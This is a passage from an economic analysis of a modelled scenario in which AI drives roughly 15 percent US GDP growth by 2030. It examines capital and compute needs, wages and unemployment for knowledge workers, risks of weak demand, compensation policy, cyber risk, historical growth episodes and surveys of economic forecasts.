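The model has only one kind of capital, so it doesn't distinguish data centres from houses or trucks, but its equations imply how much of the total AI would use. In 2030 the work that AI does alone accounts for about 12 percent of spending, or $5.2 trillion, all of which goes to the owners of capital as rent. At $13.35 of rent per $100 of capital, that corresponds to $39 trillion of AI capital. The other $27 trillion is ordinary capital, which has to grow by 23 percent because a larger economy needs more buildings, vehicles and factory equipment. The argument for a high elasticity, that companies can build computing capacity within a year or two, doesn't apply to ordinary capital.

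The $39 trillion is probably too high, because chips go out of date much faster than the 5 percent a year that the model assumes for all capital. If AI hardware lost 20 percent of its value a year, owners would have to charge about $28 a year per $100 of hardware, and the same $5.2 trillion of rent would pay for only $18 trillion of hardware. Even that is far above present plans. If the cloud companies' spending doubled in 2028 and again in 2029, it would total about $8 trillion from 2026 through 2029.

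This comparison treats the rent as a measure of what AI costs to run. If AI turns out to be much cheaper, the economy would need far less capital. Whether AI becomes that cheap depends on how much computing it needs to do a person's work.

### Computing power, chips and electricity

Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during the surge of 2023. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, rising 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Newer chips explain much of the difference because they move data in and out of memory faster, and running agents depends heavily on that speed.

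Memory is also the main limit on production. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to estimate how many agents could run at once. Chips made with the memory shipped through 2027 could run an estimated 33 to 171 million agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. Li and Bye caution that slow construction of data centres could delay the use of these chips.

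The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. In September 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use. In 2025 Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued that chips, energy and investment could all keep growing on trend until 2030. It named shortages of chips or power, tight regulation and a change in investors' mood as the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

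### Could the computers of 2030 do 30 percent of the work?

A rough calculation is possible, although one of its inputs is little more than a guess.

- **Work.** In the extreme scenario AI does 27 percent of labour tasks alone. The United States has about 160 million workers, so this was the work of 43 million people. Because the work has become cheap, firms order about 1.8 times as much of it, which brings the total to about 80 million people's worth.
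- **Computing per person.** AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Meta used around 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, a cheaper open model.
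- **Demand.** At 5 million tokens a day, the work of 80 million people takes 4.6 billion tokens a second. The low and high figures give 0.9 billion and 23 billion.
- **Supply.** Nvidia's newest chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce between 0.5 billion and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6. The low figure is for agents that have to keep a very long text in memory. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, which is about 134-fold in four years. The supply in January 2030 would then be at least 67 billion tokens a second.

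On these numbers, supply is about 14 times the middle estimate of demand and three times the highest. The estimate based on agents gives a similar result. If an agent worked as fast as a person but around the clock, 17 million agents could do the work of 80 million people. If an agent needed six hours to do what a person does in one, the same work would take about 100 million agents, which is within the range for chips shipped through 2027.

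The margin could disappear, though. If capacity only doubled each year, the supply for long texts would be 8 billion tokens a second, well below the highest estimate of demand. The work would also compete for capacity with AI research, other countries and other uses of AI. The models of 2030 may also be much larger than Kimi K2.6.

The least certain input is the number of tokens per person. The figures from Meta and Apple measure how much AI people use alongside their own work, and no one has measured how many tokens an agent would need to do an accountant's work for a day. It could need fewer than a software engineer uses, or many times more if it had to read thousands of documents and check its work repeatedly. The calculation is therefore too rough to show how large the margin is, but it suggests that a shortage of computing power is unlikely to prevent the extreme scenario.

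The electricity needed depends on the same guess. The chips in the supply estimate would draw about 6 gigawatts when fully used. At 5 million tokens per person, the work would take between 0.8 and 9 times that many chips, depending on the length of the texts, so it would need between 5 and 57 gigawatts at today's efficiency. The high figure is about an eighth of average US electricity use. Newer chips would need less power, but connecting even half of the high figure to the grid by 2030 would be hard.

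### If AI is much cheaper than the model assumes

The scenario's capital requirement looks impossible to meet, while its computing requirement looks manageable. The two results conflict because Korinek and colleagues assumed the cost of AI's work instead of deriving it from the cost of chips. Their assumed cost for the work of an average person in 2030 is about $65,000 a year, or $260 per working day, close to Apple's $300 limit.

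By 2030, AI could save far more than 55 percent per task. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the 30 percent of labour tasks that AI does became almost free, output under the scenario's production formula would be about 38 percent above the no-AI path, even with no additional capital and everyone staying in their present kind of work. So 15 percent growth requires either $66 trillion of capital or AI that saves much more than 55 percent per task.

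This is the best reply to the investment arithmetic, but it has two problems. Much of the cost of using AI today is the time people spend checking and correcting its work, and cheaper chips don't reduce that. Demand may also keep the best models expensive. Epoch AI finds that token use has been growing about 10-fold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply, and expects a shortage that raises the price of the most capable models while everyday users move to smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending has been growing fourfold a year. Anthropic would probably not be increasing its spending that fast if the computing it needed were becoming almost free.

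### Interest rates as a test of expectations

Households that expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Interest rates therefore have to rise until enough people are willing to postpone spending. Economists write the link as

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption per person,

where the real rate is the rate after inflation, and θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. This is known as the Euler equation, and Korinek and colleagues note that their model lacks it. They write that including it could raise the return to capital substantially, and they plan to add it to a later version.

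If θ equals 1, a common choice, and consumption grows as fast as GDP, growth that is 13 points faster raises the required return by 13 points. The net return would then have to be almost 20 percent instead of 8.3. The shortcut implies that firms facing that return would want no more capital than they would without AI, and output would gain little beyond the rise in TFP. But slower growth would lower the return that savers demand, so the economy would settle somewhere in between, with growth below 15 percent.

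The same reasoning offers a way to check what investors expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term real interest rates would be high if markets expected AI to transform the economy soon. They argued that rates would also be high if people expected AI to kill them, because they would see no point in saving.

The extreme scenario raises the logarithm of GDP by 0.281. Spread over ten years, this would raise the real yield on a ten-year bond by about 2.8 percentage points with θ at 1, and by twice as much with θ at 2. A thirty-year bond would yield only about 0.9 points more. Ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds yielded around 2 percent for most of 2024 and 2025, compared with more than 4 percent in early 2000, during the dot-com boom. Through 2025, investors were not acting as if they thought such a scenario likely. But a one in ten chance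 of it would have added only a quarter to half a point to the yield, too little to distinguish from other influences on bonds.

Capital spending is also a market signal, and it points to faster growth. The Wachters estimated that, for their investment to make sense, AI companies must expect the sector's productivity to rise by about 170 percent. That would raise GDP by about 5 percentage points by 2030, which is between the modest and the substantial scenario. Their estimates go as high as 58 points, but only if further productivity booms follow, each with a 50 percent chance in 2029 and in 2030. Windfall Trust points out that companies may also be overbuilding, or racing to keep rivals out of the market, in which case the spending is weaker evidence about productivity.

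Their analysis also weakens the bond-market test. In their model, average growth rises from 2 to 7 percent a year, but the real return on safe bonds rises by only half a percentage point. Households don't know whether the boom will come, so they save more as a precaution, and the return on shares rises more than the return on bonds. Later work by Chow and colleagues (2026), however, finds a large effect on interest rates. In the extreme scenario, people would have even more reason to save as a precaution, because many of those who save for retirement are the knowledge workers whose jobs are at risk. Low real yields are therefore only weak evidence against very fast growth. A ten-year real yield of 5 percent would be stronger evidence for very fast growth, if government borrowing could not explain the rise.

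## Wages, unemployment and who buys the output

In the extreme scenario, owners of capital receive almost all of the extra income. Workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, but some gain a great deal and others lose.

| January 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in knowledge work, compared with the no-AI path | – | 0.4 percent higher | 0.3 percent lower | 11.5 percent lower |
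| Pay in other occupations, compared with the no-AI path | – | 1.1 percent higher | 5.9 percent higher | 33.6 percent higher |
| Jobs in knowledge work, change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 percent | −3.9 percent | −21.5 percent |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9 percent | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Unemployment overall | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
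| Labour share | 60.0 percent | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Total labour income, compared with the no-AI path | – | 0.6 percent higher | 1.4 percent higher | 0.5 percent higher |

The no-AI path includes ordinary wage growth, so knowledge workers in the extreme scenario earn about 6 percent less in January 2030 than in mid-2026. Pay in other occupations rises by roughly 40 percent over the same period. For comparison, the annual unemployment rate peaked just below 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis and at about 8 percent during the pandemic.

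In mid-2026, of every 100 people in the labour force, about 60 do knowledge work, 36 do other work and 4 are unemployed. By January 2030, 47 do knowledge work, 41 do other work and 12 are unemployed, because knowledge work has lost 13 jobs while other occupations have added 5.

### From lost tasks to lost jobs

Korinek and colleagues use a search-and-matching model, in which unemployed people and unfilled jobs exist side by side because it takes time to bring them together. The process has five steps:

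1. AI takes over tasks, so firms need fewer knowledge workers at the current wage. A much lower wage would keep everyone employed, but actual pay closes only half of that gap in a year.
2. Firms stop replacing people who leave, and lay off any others they don't need. Normally about 7 or 8 percent of knowledge workers leave their jobs for unemployment each year. By a rough calculation, the number that the economy needs falls by about 12 percent of its original level in 2029 alone, so firms have to lay people off.
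3. A richer economy wants more building, cooking and care. Employers in those occupations advertise each month for half of the workers they lack.
4. The unemployed look for work in both groups of occupations, but an hour of searching outside a knowledge worker's own group is worth only 4 percent of an hour inside it. In normal times it is worth 17 percent.
5. The number of hires depends on both the job openings and the people searching for them, and it can't exceed either. Builders therefore have vacancies they can't fill while programmers are out of work.

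The 4 percent is an assumption, since AI has not yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure it. Past data suggest that it is low but not absurd. When unemployed sales and office workers find a job, it is outside knowledge work 28 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for managers and professionals. A value fitted to managers and professionals alone would be about 9 percent. Korinek and colleagues argue that changing occupation gets harder when many people try it at once.

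In the model, a former programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, which is a generous assumption. In past studies, displaced workers who found new jobs earned 10 to 20 percent less than before, and the losses were concentrated among those who changed occupation. Workers who switch would probably see little of the 33.6 percent wage rise for some time.

### Pay cuts or layoffs

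Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different speeds of wage adjustment.

| Time for pay to close half the gap | Pay in knowledge work | Jobs in knowledge work | Unemployment overall | GDP, compared with the no-AI path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.2 percent | −1.3 percent | 3.1 percent | 36.6 percent higher |
| One year (the scenario) | −11.5 percent | −21.5 percent | 11.9 percent | 32.4 percent higher |
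| About two and a half years | −2.9 percent | −25.9 percent | 13.9 percent | 30.5 percent higher |
| About seven years | +2.8 percent | −28.5 percent | 15.2 percent | 29.2 percent higher |

Pay cuts save jobs but reduce knowledge workers' total earnings. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, pay has to fall by about 2 percent for firms to employ 1 percent more knowledge workers. Total earnings fall by 43 percent if pay adjusts at once, by 31 percent in the scenario, and by about 27 percent if pay hardly moves. GDP is therefore highest when pay adjusts at once, even though knowledge workers as a group earn least in that case. Slow adjustment, however, concentrates the losses on those who lose their jobs.

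The evidence on wages is mixed. People who keep their jobs rarely take a pay cut, which supports the bottom row, but new hires' pay closely follows productivity. Korinek and colleagues chose one year because this shock would be large, visible and permanent, and because pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020. Three and a half years is a short time for pay to fall across most of the workforce, so unemployment of 14 or 15 percent seems at least as plausible as 12 percent.

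### Where the extra income goes

Out of every $100 of GDP on the no-AI path, knowledge workers earn about $37, other workers $23 and owners of capital $40. In the extreme scenario, GDP is about $132, of which knowledge workers earn $26, other workers $34 and owners of capital $73. Workers together still earn about $60, but their share of GDP falls from 60 to 45 percent.

In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by four percentage points, slightly less than its total decline in the four decades after 1980. It falls almost four times as much in the extreme scenario.

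Workers would do worse if investors supplied less capital than the scenario assumes, because machines would be scarcer and their owners could charge more for them. With a capital supply elasticity of 1 instead of 3, the labour share is 41 percent and total labour income is about 17 percent below the no-AI path.

### The argument for a collapse in demand

If owners of capital receive another $33 for every $100 of no-AI GDP, someone has to spend it or firms can't sell what they make. Moll and Imas list this as the third assumption behind double-digit growth: people buy the output, and firms invest to produce it. The Anthropic model assumes this too. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot produce a downturn in which layoffs reduce spending and lead to more layoffs, so the 15 percent figure does not account for that risk.

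*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a Citrini Research essay that unsettled Wall Street in February 2026, describes such a downturn. In its scenario, which Citrini says is not a prediction, companies replace office staff with AI, spend the savings on more AI and then lay off more people. Former high earners default on their mortgages, the S&P 500 share index falls by 38 percent and unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, according to the summary in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg 2026). The essay calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that enriches the owners of computing power but never reaches consumers. In the model's extreme scenario, unemployment is even higher, yet the economy booms, largely because the model assumes that all output is bought.

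*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might automate even if they all foresee the resulting loss of sales. Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI does the same work for $30, which saves the firm $70. The worker replaces 30 percent of the lost income and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If the industry has ten firms, the one that automated loses only $3.50 of this, and its rivals lose the other $31.50. Every firm therefore automates. In an industry with many firms, they automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task could fully correct this.

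In the basic version of their model, owners spend nothing on the industry's products, but firms still sell everything they make, at lower prices. This reduces profits, but the model doesn't show that output would fall. For the extreme scenario, the argument is mainly a reason to expect fast adoption, since firms would not slow down to protect their customers' incomes.

### The reply, and when it fails

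Flight (2026), writing for the trading firm Citadel Securities in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, gives the standard reply to the worry that automation will make demand collapse. Cheaper production lowers prices, which raises what people's incomes can buy. Owners reinvest their profits, pay them out, spend them or pay tax on them. Demand would collapse only if labour income vanished and owners spent nothing. The Engels' pause offers some historical support. Lichtenberg describes it as a period in late eighteenth and early nineteenth century Britain when output per person rose while wages stagnated, though growth then was far slower than 15 percent a year.

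Every dollar of output is someone's income, but people can save income instead of spending it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants no more than ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, the owners buy 200 items a day, and machines that could produce 10,000 stand idle.

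In Imas's model, workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar and owners spend 20 cents. When the labour share falls from 60 to 5 percent and people soon have enough of what has become cheap, GDP falls by nearly half. This version leaves out investment. In a second version, investment starts at 15 percent of output and would have to rise above 50 percent to keep the economy from shrinking.

The same arithmetic gives a less alarming result for the extreme scenario, where the labour share is 45 percent. Investment would have to be about 30 percent of output for firms to sell everything they made. That is double Imas's starting figure but well below China's peak of about 45 percent.

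The scenario requires much more investment than that. Building its capital stock on time would take more than the country's entire output in 2029, so during the build-up the economy would be short of goods rather than buyers. Shortages of demand and capital are therefore unlikely to occur together. Demand would become a problem if investors doubted the boom and did not build, or after they had finished building.

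Wachter and Wachter warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. If these firms cut that investment, the economy would lose new capital and a major source of spending.

Lower interest rates are the usual remedy for too much saving, since they encourage others to borrow and invest. The remedy fails if rates reach their floor near zero before borrowing and investment rise enough to absorb the saving, which Imas calls the stagnation trap. This seems unlikely in the scenario, where the return to capital rises to 8.3 percent, but it could happen if the boom faltered after firms had laid off millions of people.

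Debt is another weak point. Falling prices help people who still have an income, but the dollar amount owed on a mortgage does not fall with them. A laid-off lawyer with a large mortgage stops eating out and cancels the new kitchen, which reduces demand for work in the occupations that are supposed to absorb people like her. The 33.6 percent pay rise in those occupations depends on owners of capital buying enough meals, kitchens and care to replace the spending that laid-off workers cut.

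Imas concludes that AI probably won't make the economy shrink, because labour's share of income would have to fall much further than most forecasts suggest. People also keep finding new things to want, and governments would intervene. But he expects weak demand to push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. That seems right for the extreme scenario too, where a modest shortfall in spending could reduce growth by several percentage points without causing a slump.

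He also discusses a slower danger, too little saving, which Seth Benzell and colleagues have modeled. Young people save out of their wages, so when automation lowers wages, the capital stock shrinks. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point. Each period lasts 30 to 40 years, so the model has little bearing on growth in 2029.

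### Compensating knowledge workers

Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would keep knowledge workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI. That is about $4 trillion in 2030, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. They estimate that the rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent ahead. In an interview reported in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, Anthropic's Jack Clark said that growth on this scale would give governments options unimaginable today, and that policymakers should "get ready to spend".

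The gain available to share is smaller than the increase in GDP. For every $100 of GDP without AI, AI would add $32, but about $10 of that would go to replacing the additional capital as it wears out. If foreigners had supplied all the extra capital, they would collect another $16, leaving Americans only about $6 better off in total. The domestic winners would then have to give up about two-thirds of their gains to compensate knowledge workers fully.

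The way governments raise the money also affects investment. A tax of about a quarter of the return to capital would pay for the whole transfer, but it would reduce the after-tax return from 8.3 to 6.2 percent, slightly less than owners earn without AI. In the model, owners would then have no reason to supply extra capital. A tax on consumption or on the higher wages of builders and cooks would discourage investment less. Imas prefers a national investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, with shares that citizens could not sell. This would give money to people who spend it, without discouraging investment as a tax could.

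Compensating workers is hardest when AI displaces many people but saves little. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption and a scarce supply of capital. In this example, GDP rises by 7.2 percent, and holding knowledge workers' income steady would take 84 percent of the gain.

### Political resistance

In the extreme scenario, even the knowledge workers who keep their jobs earn less than they would have without AI. Knowledge workers are most of the workforce, so a majority of workers would have reason to support limits on automation while it was happening. Compensation might weaken support for limits, but governments have seldom provided it on this scale. Korinek and colleagues point out that the regions hurt by Chinese import competition mostly did not receive it.

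Some of the pressure for limits on automation comes from Anthropic, which published the scenario. In June 2026 it set out policies for three levels of disruption: unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above historical peaks (Anthropic 2026). At the second level it would support government rules on how quickly firms displace workers. It wants the rules to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. Unemployment in the extreme scenario would probably pass 10 percent during 2029, the year growth is supposed to reach 15 percent, so the rules could keep growth from reaching that rate.

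Safety concerns could also lead to limits. EconoTimes' *Cyber attacks?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, in September 2026.

The effect on growth would depend on the type of limit. A one-year pause in 2027 could move the boom to 2030, with about the same peak growth rate. A rule that spread the same job losses over seven years instead of three and a half would lower the peak to about 9 percent, by the earlier rough calculation.

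### Cyberattacks

Moll and Imas's fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value. The risk of such incidents is growing. *Who Pays?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos model helped large technology companies find more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws within a month, five to ten times as fast as before. This helps defenders only if they repair the flaws before attackers use similar tools to find them.

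Estimates of the added cybersecurity costs are small next to a 32 percent gain in GDP. Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (2026), a post on an economics blog, cites a 20 percent increase in cyber costs, or an extra $100 billion a year worldwide, which is less than a tenth of a percent of world output. Marginal Revolution's *Numbers, numbers, numbers* (2026) uses insurance market forecasts to estimate that costs might very roughly double by 2030, which would add about $500 billion a year. Cyber insurance premiums are falling even as AI attacks accelerate, according to Recamara's *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (2026). But insurers may be underpricing the risk, because some ordinary property policies could also turn out to cover cyber losses.

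Estimates from economic models are larger because they include the investments that firms never make. Gomes, Mihet and Rishabh (2023) find in *Cyber Risk-Driven Innovation in the Modern Data Economy* that cybercrime lowers productivity and slows growth. Baksy and Caratelli estimate that cyber risk reduces the number of new firms by 4 percent and total output by 1.7 percent. If AI doubled that output loss and the whole increase came in 2029, growth that year would still be close to 14 percent.

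These estimates describe an economy in which people do most of the work. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of all knowledge work, and a successful attack on a major AI provider could stop much of it at once. Firms that had laid off their staff could not quickly go back to their old way of working.

Fear of a disaster, even if none occurs, could make firms more cautious about giving AI agents access to payments, customer records and internal systems. If firms therefore gave AI only 40 percent of suitable work instead of 60 percent, the gain in output per worker would be about a third smaller. That loss would be far larger than the direct cost of the attacks in any of these estimates.

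## Past fast growth, present forecasts and a bet

Economies have grown by 15 percent a year before, including that of the United States for three straight years during the Second World War. Elsewhere, growth near that rate has mostly occurred in poorer countries adopting technology that richer ones already had, or in countries recovering from a collapse. The extreme scenario would be unprecedented because it would happen in a rich country at peace, starting from nearly full employment.

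### Fast growth in the past

Output per head in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century, and electricity, cars and computers did not change that average for long. GDP grows faster because the population grows too. It has risen by an average of 3.1 percent a year since 1947, according to *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser. It has not grown by as much as 9 percent in any calendar year since 1947.

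The table compares the extreme scenario with faster episodes, using official national statistics.

| Episode | Growth of real GDP | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1934, 1935 and 1936 | 10.8, 8.9 and 12.9 percent | Recovery from the Great Depression |
| United States, 1941, 1942 and 1943 | 17.7, 18.9 and 17.0 percent | War production |
| South Korea, 1973 | almost 15 percent | Catching up with richer countries |
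| China, 1984 and 2007 | 15.2 and 14.2 percent | Catching up with richer countries |
| United States, 1999 | 4.7 percent | The dot-com boom |
| Ireland, 2015 | about 25 percent | Multinational companies moved assets there on paper |
| United States, year to the second quarter of 2021 | about 12 percent | Reopening after the pandemic lockdowns |
| Extreme scenario, year to January 2030 | 16.6 percent | AI takes over office work |

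Growth in the war years comes closest in size. Output per head grew by 15 to 18 percent in each of them. But the number of Americans in work or in uniform rose by almost a third from 1940 to 1943, as the unemployed found jobs and many women took paid work. Output per worker rose by about 7 percent a year, less than half as fast as GDP. In the last year of the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 16.6 percent while employment falls, so output per worker has to rise by even more.

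The government was also the main buyer. Defence spending rose from about 2 percent of GDP in 1940 to well over a third by 1943, so firms could count on demand for what they made. Statisticians had to estimate the value of tanks and bombers that had no market price, so the growth figures are less certain than they look. When the orders stopped, GDP fell by more than 11 percent in 1946.

The war does weaken one objection to the extreme scenario, that large firms can't reorganise quickly. American car makers stopped producing civilian cars in early 1942 and were soon making tanks and aircraft parts. But they were under government orders, and the government paid for many of the new factories. An insurer deciding whether to let AI handle its claims has no such orders or funding.

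Rebounds are poor precedents because the economy only has to bring existing capacity back into use. American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, so the fast growth of the mid-1930s came from factories and workers that had been idle. The 12 percent rise in the year to mid-2021 left GDP only about 2 percent above its level before the pandemic.

Countries catching up with richer ones can grow quickly for much longer. China averaged close to 10 percent a year for three decades. Its firms could buy machines and copy methods that had taken other countries generations to develop, and millions of people left farms for factories, where they produced far more. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy in the magazine Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu argues that explosive growth is possible and points out that catch-up growth has reached double digits many times.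 The usual reply is that the United States has no more advanced economy to copy.

But the extreme scenario also involves catching up, because firms start out with people doing a great deal of work that AI could do more cheaply, and the economy grows as they close that gap. This makes China's experience more relevant than it first appears, and that experience suggests 15 percent growth is hard to reach. China had a far larger gap to close and invested over 40 percent of its output in its boom years, yet its growth reached 14 percent in only a handful of them.

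Ireland's GDP jumped by a quarter because a few multinational companies moved patents and other assets into the country, but ordinary incomes hardly changed. If AI companies booked profits from around the world in the United States, American GDP could likewise rise faster than Americans' living standards.

### Growth has sped up before

The case for taking very fast growth seriously also draws on a much longer record. According to a magazine article, *Eureka all day long* (2025), world output grew by about 0.1 percent a year before 1700, 0.5 percent from 1700 to 1820, and 1.9 percent by the end of the nineteenth century. Growth averaged 2.8 percent in the twentieth century. In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu adds that farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them, which would make a large acceleration "something of a historical norm".

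Growth theory offers an explanation for both the acceleration and its end. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output further. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could restore it, because a company can turn extra income into extra AI workers by buying computers. They also expect growth from how quickly an AI workforce could expand, and from automating a large part of the economy within a short time. If AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives, they put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly even.

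Clancy's main objection is the size of the jump. In a passage quoted by the American Enterprise Institute, Clancy calculates that ten years of growth at 20 percent would bring about 90 years of normal progress. The country once went from "covered wagons to rocket ships" in 90 years. Growth models leave out most of the economy's detail, and Clancy doubts that they still work so far outside the conditions they describe.

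This objection is weaker against the extreme scenario, in which the economy grows about as much in the final year as it ordinarily does in eight. Most of that growth comes from firms doing existing work more cheaply, so it does not require decades of inventions to arrive at once.

The long record also has weaknesses, because estimates of output before 1800 are rough and two or three accelerations in ten thousand years are too few to establish a pattern. Past accelerations were also slow. World growth took most of the nineteenth century to rise from 0.5 to 1.9 percent, while the extreme scenario has American growth rising more than sevenfold in three and a half years. The record is a good reason not to treat 2 percent growth as fixed, but it is almost no help in judging what could happen by 2030.

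### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey of growth forecasts so far. Several of the team work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. Two others, Basil Halperin and Phil Trammell, have written about models in which AI produces explosive growth, so the team was not hostile to the idea.

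Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. Respondents forecast average GDP growth for 2025 to 2029 and for 2045 to 2049. They then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030.

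| Group | Expected growth, 2025 to 2029 | If AI progress is rapid, 2025 to 2029 | If AI progress is rapid, 2045 to 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 4.0 percent |
| General public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 4.5 percent |

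These figures are medians. The 2.5 percent forecast is higher than most official and private forecasts for the same years, which range from 1.9 to 2.1 percent, but only slightly above the 2.4 percent average for 2021 to 2025.

The rapid case assumes more than the extreme scenario does. In it, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerk. Robots can help in any home or factory. AI does all this as cheaply and reliably as people. Economists gave this case a 14 percent chance on average, and superforecasters 12.6 percent.

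The forecasts are far below 15 percent partly because the survey measured average growth over five years, which hides a boom in the last one. By a rough calculation, the extreme scenario averages about 7 percent a year over the same period, the substantial scenario about 3.5 percent and the modest one a little over 2 percent. The forecasts for rapid progress are therefore close to the substantial scenario, while the unconditional forecasts are closer to the modest one.

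The rest of the gap is real disagreement. To explain their forecasts, economists most often pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also cited trade wars, an ageing population, lower immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some added that rapid progress could itself slow growth if many people left work or society became unstable.

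These answers imply an adoption rate in the model by Korinek and colleagues. Suppose AI could do all the work it can do in the extreme scenario, with the same savings, but firms used it for only 15 percent of that work instead of 60 percent. The shortcut used earlier then gives average growth of about 3.7 percent over the five years, the same as the median forecast of superforecasters and AI experts. Adoption in the model starts at 10 percent in mid-2026. So the forecasters were in effect assuming that adoption would hardly rise by 2030, or that something else would cancel the gains. They may be right, but that is a strong assumption if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person at most work.

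The survey is also a weak test of whether a boom will come in the 2030s. It defines rapid progress by the abilities AI reaches by the end of 2030. The first forecasting period ends a year before that and the next starts in 2045, so a few years of very fast growth could fall entirely between them. Karger and colleagues fill the gap with a straight line, which makes the economy of 2050 about 25 percent larger with rapid progress than in the economists' main forecast, a smaller gain than the extreme scenario produces by 2030.

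Forecasts also vary widely around the medians. For 2025 to 2029 with rapid progress, the economists' combined forecasts run from 1.2 percent at the 10th percentile to 6.4 percent at the 90th. Among AI experts, the 90th percentile reached 10 percent, where the researchers capped the answers, and some individuals went well above that.

Only about 3 percent of the experts the team contacted finished the survey, and just two of the economists belonged to its "well-known" group. Respondents also answered before most of the AI progress of 2026. They might now consider the rapid case much more likely, but even certainty of rapid progress would raise the median economist's growth forecast for these years only from 2.5 to 3.3 percent.

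Anthropic's survey of 10,980 US adults in August 2026 implies a much higher figure. When Korinek and colleagues put the median answers into their model, the result was close to the substantial scenario, with growth of around 5 percent by 2030. About one respondent in ten gave answers close to the extreme scenario. But the survey asked what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, and the growth rate came from the model. Members of the public whom Karger and colleagues asked to forecast growth directly expected 2.4 percent. Many people seem to expect very capable AI without expecting the economy to change much. Either they have overlooked what their view of AI implies, or they doubt that models like Korinek's describe the economy well.

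### Economists and AI insiders

Tom Cunningham has collected 14 published forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025, ranging from Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 additional percentage points of growth a year to 30 points in the GATE model. Twelve are below 3 points, and the other two, GATE and Korinek's 2024 paper with Donghyun Suh, are at 18 points or more. The figures are not fully comparable, since some are for Europe and some measure productivity instead of GDP. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calculates that by 2035 the difference between the lowest and highest forecasts is nearly a quadrillion dollars.

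The two high forecasts describe an economy in which AI eventually automates everything, while the low ones mostly start from what language models could do in 2023 and 2024. The extreme scenario adds a little over 14 points in its final year, which falls in the gap between the two groups. It assumes much better AI than the low forecasts do, but people still do the physical work.

People who build high-growth models don't always accept the models' forecasts. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not personally predict 30 percent average growth over the next ten years, because he expects growth that fast to come later and is unsure of the model.

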